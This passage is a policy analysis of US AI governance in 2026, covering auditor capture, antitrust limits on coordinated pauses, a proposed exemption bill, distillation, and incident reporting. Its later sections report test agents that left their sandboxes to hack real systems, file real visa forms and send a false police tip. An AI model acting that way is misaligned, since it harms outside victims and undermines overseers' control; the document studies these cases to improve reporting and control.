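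### Capture and the proposed remedies

Critics of SB 813 objected to privatizing a public duty, which could make capture easier. Auditors may be swayed by the hope of a job with the developer as well as by fees. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official digest of the final law describes a narrower rule against seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Ohio's bill includes a one-year ban for members of the council that would advise on licenses, but the official analysis lists no equivalent for the verifiers' staff.

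The threat of losing a license is weaker when few other verifiers can do the same work. If Connecticut approves five verifiers and only two can test frontier models, revoking the approval of one of those two would leave developers with no choice of verifier and the state with no second verifier for comparison. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four, and prosecutors later settled a criminal tax case against KPMG, one of the four, without seeking a conviction that might have destroyed it.

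Anthropic's proposal includes a better answer to the payment problem, which is for the government to fund evaluators directly or arrange a common fund. Developers could pay into that fund in proportion to their revenue, and a public agency could assign the auditors, as in Gujarat. None of the state laws on verifiers does this. Assigning auditors would remove the customer choice that defines a regulatory market, but the evidence from ratings and pollution suggests that this choice causes much of the harm.

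Common funding would not stop an agency under political pressure from assigning friendly auditors. Publishing the reasons for each assignment would help, as would letting a second auditor repeat a random sample of the work. The agency would still need a few specialists of its own to settle disagreements between the auditors.

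## Antitrust law and threat sharing between AI companies

A self-regulatory organization for AI would have competing developers agree on how to behave, and such agreements draw scrutiny under American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A company can delay its own model, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with a rival that both will wait.

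### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason. They examine the market and ask whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it. A few types of agreement are illegal per se, so a court condemns them without considering the reasons behind them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output.

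A joint delay could easily count as an output restriction. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses four versions of a coordinated pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, developers stop work on a type of model when tests reveal a dangerous capability, and resume once they have adequate precautions.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
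|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to test, notify each other and pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause if one model fails | Uncertain |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

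With the mutual auditor, developers can argue for the rule of reason because an independent body applies objective tests. But one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, also points out that an effective pause needs firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, and these are the terms a plaintiff would use to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

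Public safety is a weak defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better outcomes, so a defendant could not argue that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause on frontier AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. No court has tested that argument, so a cautious company lawyer would avoid relying on it.

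Exchanging security data carries less antitrust risk. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to it, and a warning about a security flaw does not reduce anyone's output. But companies can also reveal release dates, costs or customers in the same conversation, which would help rivals coordinate their business decisions.

An antitrust case could be expensive. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and private parties can recover three times their losses. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint focuses on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling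 for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for an exemption.

The subscribers will have to show that a public exchange of views amounted to an agreement. That may be difficult, because courts have held that rivals do not break the law merely by watching and matching each other's conduct. But even a weak case can take years and expose a company's internal messages.

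Companies also have less official advice than they used to. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which described "safety zones" for joint projects unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, partly because the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, notes that the agencies offered no replacement. The 2014 statement on cyber threats is still in force, but it focuses on technical data such as internet addresses and does not clearly cover methods for getting past a model's safeguards. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. By August, they had issued no advice on AI security.

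### Distillation: a threat that no company sees whole

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer can distill its own models to make cheaper versions. American companies call it adversarial distillation when a rival hides its identity, sends a model huge numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the answers.

Anthropic found that Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary by Senator Adam Schiff's office of a bill to allow more cooperation. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. One account on its own may therefore look normal, so an investigator has to find what connects the accounts.

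If attackers spread their accounts across three developers, each developer sees only part of the pattern. One may notice a shared network address, and another may notice a set of nearly identical prompts. Attackers can also move to another company when one blocks them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts. A hash is a digital fingerprint that lets two companies check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text.

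Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, told Congress that the necessary information is spread across many companies. According to Just Security, he testified that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The distinction makes legal sense because identifying an attack mostly requires exchanging data. Countering it could mean agreeing to refuse the same customers, which resembles a boycott, or to restrict new models to trusted users, which resembles an output restriction.

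Distillation matters for safety because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and its developer may publish the weights. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a similar gap in cyber abilities had narrowed, with open-weight models trailing closed ones by six to ten months in 2025 and by four to seven in mid-2026. Neither comparison isolates the effect of distillation, since the developers catching up also do their own research. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3.

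### From Mythos to a coordination group

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company's tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws, some of them decades old, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix their software first. Within weeks, the commentator Madhavi Singh warned that the coalition itself might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

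The Trump administration, which had promised a hands-off approach to AI, became more involved as worries about such models grew. It imposed export controls on Mythos and the more restricted Fable for 18 days. In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before their release. Earlier press reports had mentioned 90 days.

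The order also told the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director to bring AI developers together with operators of essential services. The White House announced the resulting group in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Its members are to share the software vulnerabilities that advanced AI finds, coordinate their responses and avoid duplicating work. Through the group, hospitals, banks and energy companies may receive warnings that the Frontier Model Forum is not obliged to give them. The group includes developers of open-source models, but National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross did not name the companies taking part.

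An executive order cannot change antitrust law. Several developers might think 30 days is too short and want to give the government 60. Any developer that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, but if they all agreed to do it, they could be sued over the delay.

### The proposed exemption, clause by clause

The pending Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105 and H.R. 9914) would give such companies a defense. It is modeled on the 2015 Act for cyber threats. Two Democrats, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative George Whitesides, and two Republicans, Senator Jim Banks and Representative Bob Latta, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

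The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* defines a covered risk as the potential for AI to do at least one of the following:

1. Be stolen, distilled, turned into a weapon, developed or deployed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity they control, in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
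3. Disrupt critical infrastructure, with a likely significant impact on security or public health or safety.
4. Substantially reduce the ability of the responsible people to monitor, control or shut down the AI.
5. Improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.
6. Be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the first five, or that benefits one of the four countries.

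The list covers security and loss of control broadly but omits harms such as discrimination and fraud, so companies could not use the bill to defend a joint delay over those harms.

Section 3(a)(1) protects the exchange of information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. Section 3(a)(2) protects agreements to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce a covered risk. Any organization outside the federal government can use either clause, whether or not it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

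Both clauses require companies to act exclusively for security, but the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to have other purposes. Without that allowance, a company might lose the protection because one executive mentioned a commercial benefit.

**Prior written notice.** Before starting a joint delay, companies must tell the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division which risk they are addressing and how far the restriction goes. They do not need to get approval or wait for an answer. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. Companies that only exchange information do not have to notify anyone, although the sponsors' summary describes notice as necessary before "any coordinated action".

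A company that receives information or help must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. For example, its security team might be allowed to read a rival's test results, but not its product team.

**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. Customers could still sue, and the company might have to litigate much of an expensive case before winning. The bill uses the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state laws that are consistent with federal law. It could not protect anyone from competition law in Europe.

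The Justice Department must withhold the notice from the public and can use it only to seek an injunction. This protects details that might help an attacker, but it also means customers might never learn why a product was late. It is unclear whether the department could show the notice to CAISI, whose specialists could judge whether the danger was real.

The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption does not block the injunction if the companies fail to prove their purpose, or if the attorney general shows that their actions are reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

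Under section 3(d)(1), the exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price information, but this limit applies only to the information-sharing clause. The delay clause has no such list, a gap that the sponsors' summary does not mention. Price-fixing would still fall outside the delay clause, because setting a price is not a limit on releasing or using AI. Market division is less clear. For example, two developers might agree that one will keep its model out of hospitals and the other out of banks, because each has found dangers in that setting. This agreement limits deployment and could have a security purpose, but it also leaves each company with less competition. A sham agreement would probably fail the exclusive-purpose test, but only after a dispute about motives.

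The gap may be partly deliberate, because a strict ban on boycotts could prevent developers from jointly refusing accounts they suspect of distillation. If they treated that refusal as a limit on the use of their models, they would need to notify the Justice Department first. Congress could instead extend the ban to joint delays and add an exception for blocking attackers.

Earlier drafts gave the government more control. Latta's June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), required notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Either agency could have ended the exemption by determining that companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. That version also protected only the exchange of information and assistance to coordinate a delay, while the bill expressly covers the agreement to delay. The bill would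 give companies more certainty, but the Justice Department would have to persuade a court before it could stop them.

### An example: a joint 60-day hold

Suppose developers A and B are each about to release a model, and each finds in testing that its model can write working attacks on the software that controls power stations. They want to delay both releases for 60 days while the software's maker repairs the flaws.

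Under current law, a customer could sue them for restricting output. If a court found that the hold had cost customers $100 million, it would award triple that amount, $300 million. If the companies had a 10% chance of losing, their expected cost would be $30 million, plus legal fees. This is the antitrust cost, c, in the release game described earlier. If the bill reduced the chance of losing to 2%, the expected damages would fall to $6 million. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the bill could lower the cost of cooperation without removing it.

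The bill would treat the companies' possible actions differently:

| Action | Protected? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A sends B the results of its tests | Yes, if in good faith | The results concern a cyber weapon and critical infrastructure |
| They notify the Justice Department, then hold both models for 60 days | Yes, if they can prove their purpose | The notice names the risk and the restriction |
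| They start the hold and send the notice two days later | No, at least for the first two days | Notice must come first |
| They extend the hold to 90 days without a new notice | Probably not after day 60 | The notice described a shorter restriction |
| B uses A's results to improve its coding product | Not for B | B must use them for security |
| They also delay a harmless image generator | No | It poses no covered risk |
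| They agree on prices for the launch | No | A price does not reduce the risk |

The companies would find the exclusive purpose hardest to prove. In the release game, waiting together is both safer and more profitable than releasing together, so a plaintiff could argue that profit was the real reason. A sales manager's message welcoming the extra time would support that argument. The companies' best evidence would be test results from before the agreement, a schedule based on the repairs, and an early end to the hold if the repairs finished sooner.

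The Justice Department could seek an injunction if it thought the danger was a pretext. It could also argue that the hold increased the risk. Suppose a less careful developer, C, plans to release a similar model on day 20, and power companies need A's model to find their weak points before then. Keeping the model from everyone would leave the power companies less prepared. A and B could answer this argument by giving them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

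Even an injunction would only end the agreement, and A and B could each still decide independently to wait. The department would also have to act fast, because the hold could start as soon as the notice arrived and might end before a court held a full hearing.

### Is antitrust fear the main barrier?

Supporters of the bill blame antitrust law for much of the lack of cooperation. A Just Security article calls fear of antitrust cases "a central factor" and reports that employees of leading developers often say privately that company lawyers stop them from working together. Meserole's testimony supports this claim. Both sources have a stake in the issue. People at the Law Reform Institute, which developed a similar proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, wrote the article, and the Forum's members would benefit from the exemption. The article also acknowledges that competition and personal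 rivalries may limit cooperation.

Companies have cooperated where they wanted to. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the tests may have covered only public models because the companies feared antitrust scrutiny of work on unreleased ones. The companies may equally have wanted to keep unreleased models secret from a competitor, and the tests are consistent with either explanation.

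Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* that OpenAI had asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal. However, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work".

The claim is more convincing for distillation than for joint delays. All the American developers lose when someone copies their models, and each could gain from a warning. If they still avoid the subject, fear of legal trouble is a good explanation, though probably not a complete one, since sharing attack data can also reveal a company's customers. Under the 2015 Act, sharing through the government's cyber exchange collapsed when a major contributor stopped, despite legal protection, which suggests some caution about the claim.

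An exemption alone is not enough to secure joint delays. Even if c falls to zero, a developer in the release game still does best by releasing while its rival waits. An exemption helps more if the companies expect to face the choice repeatedly. With an antitrust cost of 1 in each round of joint delay, they will keep waiting only if they value each round at least half as much as the one before. Without that cost, they need to value it only a third as much. Rivalry therefore seems to be the larger barrier to delay, and antitrust law makes delay harder still.

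### Guidance instead of an exemption

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked unnamed antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance on existing law. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not report how many experts answered, so their responses are better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is.

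One respondent worried that Congress would write a rule that new technology would soon make obsolete or that served short-term politics, and noted that agencies can change guidance more easily. Another doubted that a one-size-fits-all exemption from Congress would be coherent or good for competition. A third noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. A fourth argued that the best policy was to regulate AI directly, since developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

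A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, though it excludes agreements to restrict output. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that such routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests.

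Guidance may well be enough for routine sharing of threat data. The agencies could state that exchanging attack patterns, hashed prompts and test results is normally lawful if companies leave out prices and product plans. This would address much of what company lawyers seem to fear and could take effect without a vote in Congress.

Guidance would be much less useful for joint delays. It does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the September lawsuit shows that private plaintiffs will sue. A business review can take months, longer than a 60-day hold. The agencies can also withdraw their advice, as they did in 2024. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at a specified danger level, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The statute would also bind a developer that refused to join an agreement, which neither guidance nor an exemption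 can do.

### Opposition and current status

Opponents of an exemption include people who otherwise disagree about AI regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has often criticized technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

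In October 2026 the Trump administration called the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning building a barrier against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies had asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration may be more open to the information-sharing half of the bill, since it had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation.

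The sponsors have also tried to attach their proposal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July contains a similar amendment from Schiff and Banks, which the Senate left pending without debate that day. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. By early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have enacted the exemption, either in the defense bill or as a separate law.

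## Incident reporting to the US government in 2026

An antitrust exemption would let developers warn one another without telling the government. For most of 2026, federal officials depended on what companies chose to disclose. President Trump's June executive order on reviewing new models did not compel companies to share information about them, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). By October, after a series of incidents with AI agents, the White House was demanding reports, although Congress had not passed a law requiring them.

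### Agents that left their tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside the test. The cases were broadly similar. Testers gave an agent a task, often a hacking exercise, in an environment that was meant to be closed but had a route to the internet, and the agent continued the task on somebody's real system.

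Anthropic reported four such cases. Its September review found that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data.

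The companies were often slow to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini case, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. After the Hugging Face break-in, however, OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders investigate. In each case, the company decided how much the victims and the public learned.

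No federal law clearly requires a company to report an escape of this kind. The state laws define incidents so narrowly that no escape so far has clearly qualified. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is also hard to apply because prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. If the engineers intended a closed test, it is hard to identify anyone who did that. A victim might still be able to sue for negligence, which requires carelessness rather than intent, but it would first have to learn that the escape had affected it.

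### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the White House commitments of 2023. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

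1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

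Large banks organize their risk management similarly. The design can catch an honest mistake by one team, because another team is supposed to look for it, but it is weaker against a decision by the company's leaders. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who displeased him. None of the four layers includes telling the government or an outside victim about a failure.

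The accord creates no legal duties. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, while the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. They also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards.

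### The Super Intelligence Force and its demand

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and leads it with FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael, the defense under secretary for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

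The task force acted within a week. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through the department's public website. The next day the task force told all AI companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Its leaders warned that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

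According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the task force described reporting as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but did not specify any penalty or means of enforcement. This description does not settle whether companies are legally required to report, because a president can direct federal agencies but normally needs a basis in statute to impose a new duty on private companies.

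On 15 October, the task force held its first formal meeting and adopted its charter. That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Its members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They put Michael in charge of building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they did not discuss new laws or rules.

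| Step in 2026 | What companies should do | Legal basis | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Offer new models for government review | Binds agencies, not companies | None |
| Accord, 29 September | Set up four layers of control | A signed promise | None |
| Task force demand, 9 October | Report incidents at once and repair the harm | No federal statute clearly requires it | None |
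| Federal guidance, 16 October | Follow ten practices for handling incidents | Voluntary | None |

Companies may well comply anyway, because the government buys their products and can restrict their exports, as it briefly did with two Anthropic models. Days after the accord, the FTC also hinted that it might take AI companies to court over unsafe products. Such pressure can work quickly, but it works best on companies that need something from the government. It also gives companies no clear rule to follow. For example, a developer that learns of an odd event cannot look up whether "immediately" means the next day or after its engineers have worked out what happened.

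### What counts as an incident

On 16 October, three federal agencies published guidance that at least supplies some definitions. They were the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though deployers may use it too. It separates three kinds of event:

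- **Control incident.** An agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and these actions compromise the limits or the human oversight that the operator had imposed. The limits can be explicit or implicit. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.
- **Control near-miss.** An event falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.
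- **Cybersecurity incident.** An event jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system without lawful authority, or violates the law, security policies or acceptable-use rules. An imminent threat of either is enough. This definition comes from existing federal law.

An event can be both a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the problem, and a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or information is the target. This happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An agent that makes a payment or moves a robot arm without authorization may cause only a control incident. If an agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so they would not classify the event primarily as a control incident.

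The agencies' definition fits the summer's events much better than the definitions in the state laws. The agencies ask whether the operator lost control, which a company can answer before anyone gets hurt.

Two parts of the definition could still cause arguments. The agencies do not set a threshold for "significant" and leave a method for scoring severity to future work, so each company has to choose its own criteria. The exception for attackers may also be hard to apply in the first hours, when nobody knows yet whether an agent was following a hidden instruction. Classifying an incident before reporting it could delay the report by days, so it would be better to send a short notice first and correct the classification afterwards.

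In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim similarly cover harm that AI systems cause and leave out attacks on the systems, though they note that the two can be related. They define incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. The federal definition is broader in one way, since it would presumably include an agent that disabled its own monitoring for an hour and then did nothing harmful.

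### The records companies should keep

The guidance contains ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Developers should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They should give an agent access only to what its task needs, limit its network connections to an approved list where possible, and build a way to cut it off quickly. They should also run drills, work with outside auditors and open a channel through which outsiders can report an incident. Such a channel takes few resources and could matter a good deal, since the owner of a hacked system may notice the intrusion before the developer does.

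After an incident, companies should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. They should strengthen their controls before restarting the agent and keep logs that are hard to tamper with (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Ordinary logs might not be enough if the agent under investigation could edit them.

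In the final stage, a company needs to tell different things to the affected parties, the government and the public. For example, the owner of a hacked server needs to know which accounts to lock, while a federal analyst wants to know whether the same failure has happened elsewhere.

NIST had already discussed some of these questions at a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. The workshop slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority of an event that meets a definition. Michael's planned system may have to do both, since several companies should hear about some jailbreaks that might not count as an incident at any of them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*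 (2026) lists other unfinished work, including deciding how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

### The visa forms

Anthropic had asked a test model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. It filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

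Under the federal definitions, this looks like a control incident. Nobody told the model to use the real website, and no attacker was involved. The model also went beyond the practice environment, which was at least an implicit limit on its task. The only doubt is whether the term "significant" applies. A single incomplete form might not qualify, but 20 applications to a foreign-affairs ministry probably do. The small amount of harm does not affect the classification.

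It is less clear whether submitting the forms was also a cybersecurity incident. The model did not break in, since the website was open to the public and worked as designed. But the federal definition also covers violations of acceptable-use rules, and a website for real applicants presumably does not allow test submissions. If the model had opened the real form but a network filter had blocked the submission, the event would have been a near-miss.

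Even an incident as minor as the May application is worth reporting, because if Anthropic had noticed it then and fixed the cause, the model probably would not have filed the other 19.

### The false police tip

Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. The police criticized Anthropic for taking, by their account, roughly two months to detect and report it.

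The guidance lists unauthorized communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident, so this case easily qualifies if nobody had told the model to contact the police. It was probably not a cybersecurity incident in the usual sense, because a tip line exists to receive messages from strangers. The harm comes from the content of the tip, which could lead detectives to spend time on an invented crime or question an innocent person.

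| | Visa forms | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One in May, 19 in August | July |
| Detection | By 8 October | Late September |
| Notice to the affected agency | 8 October | Early October |

The time between an incident and its detection reflects how well a company monitors its agents, while the time between detection and notice reflects how willing and prepared it is to report. In the Philadelphia case, detection took about two months, and notice followed within about three weeks. A 72-hour deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident might have brought the notice forward by some days, but it would not have shortened the two months before detection. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI waited a month after discovery to give notice, so a deadline would have helped a great deal.

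A law could therefore require companies to report all three dates. Regulators would then see which companies detect problems late, even when they report them promptly after discovery. A deadline that starts at discovery could reward companies for not looking for problems. Minimum standards for monitoring would reduce that risk, as would requiring companies to explain any long gap before detection.

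*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require companies to notify the government of incidents within 24 hours, after which an agency could investigate. It compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. But the proposal covers incidents after deployment, and most of the 2026 cases happened during testing. A law based on it would need to include unreleased models to cover those cases.

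### Candor and liability

A useful report explains what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards did not work. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. In the Philadelphia case, knowing that detection took two months helps other developers see a gap in their monitoring. It could also help a person wrongly questioned by police to argue that Anthropic was careless.

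Company lawyers will therefore tend to prefer short, late and vague reports. According to Hoefer, GovAI, an AI governance research organization, recently recommended that reporting systems cover near-misses and encourage candid, early reports. Near-miss reports need the most encouragement, because a company that stays silent will probably never be asked about an incident if nobody was hurt and no outsider noticed.

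Legislators have three main ways to protect a company that reports, and each one blocks different people:

| Protection | Whom it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Competitors, journalists and attackers | The agency can use the report, and a court can order the company to hand over its copy |
| Limited immunity | The agency that grants it | Private plaintiffs, states and other agencies can still act |
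| A ban on use in court | Plaintiffs, and prosecutors if the ban covers them | Anyone can build a case from logs, emails and witnesses |

Confidentiality is the easiest protection to grant and the weakest. It also carries a security risk, because a central file of recent AI failures would be very attractive to attackers. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that commentators have raised the same concern about Gold Eagle, a federal effort to collect software vulnerabilities.

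Limited immunity has the best record, which comes from aviation. Pilots who report an inadvertent violation in time avoid a penalty, and this works partly because they mostly fear losing their licenses. AI developers do not need a license, and many of their worries are about private lawsuits, which an agency cannot prevent by promising immunity.

Banning the use of reports in court deals with those lawsuits, but it can leave injured people with less evidence. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is a reasonable compromise. It keeps a company's report, and documents written solely to prepare it, out of court, but does not protect other records of the incident. The Act also exempts reports from public-records requests and restricts how regulators can use them. However, Congress wrote it for companies that suffer a cyberattack, and in a control incident the company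 that knows most is often the one whose model carried out the attack.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how protection and penalties work together. Suppose that an honest report would expose a company to $20 million in expected claims. If the company stays silent, outsiders may find out anyway, and it then faces the same $20 million plus any penalty for concealment. Protection for reports lowers the cost of an honest one to $5 million. The table gives the chance of exposure above which reporting is cheaper than silence:

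| | No penalty for concealment | $20 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No protection for reports | Reporting is never cheaper | 50% |
| Protection for reports | 25% | 12.5% |

With both measures, a company should report even if it thinks it has only a one-in-seven chance of getting caught. A company that cares only about money should stay silent if neither is in place. The October demand came with a vague threat and no protection, so it was close to the worst case in the table. Reputation, government contracts and conscience also affect the decision, which may be why Anthropic disclosed its cases anyway.

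### The November change of course

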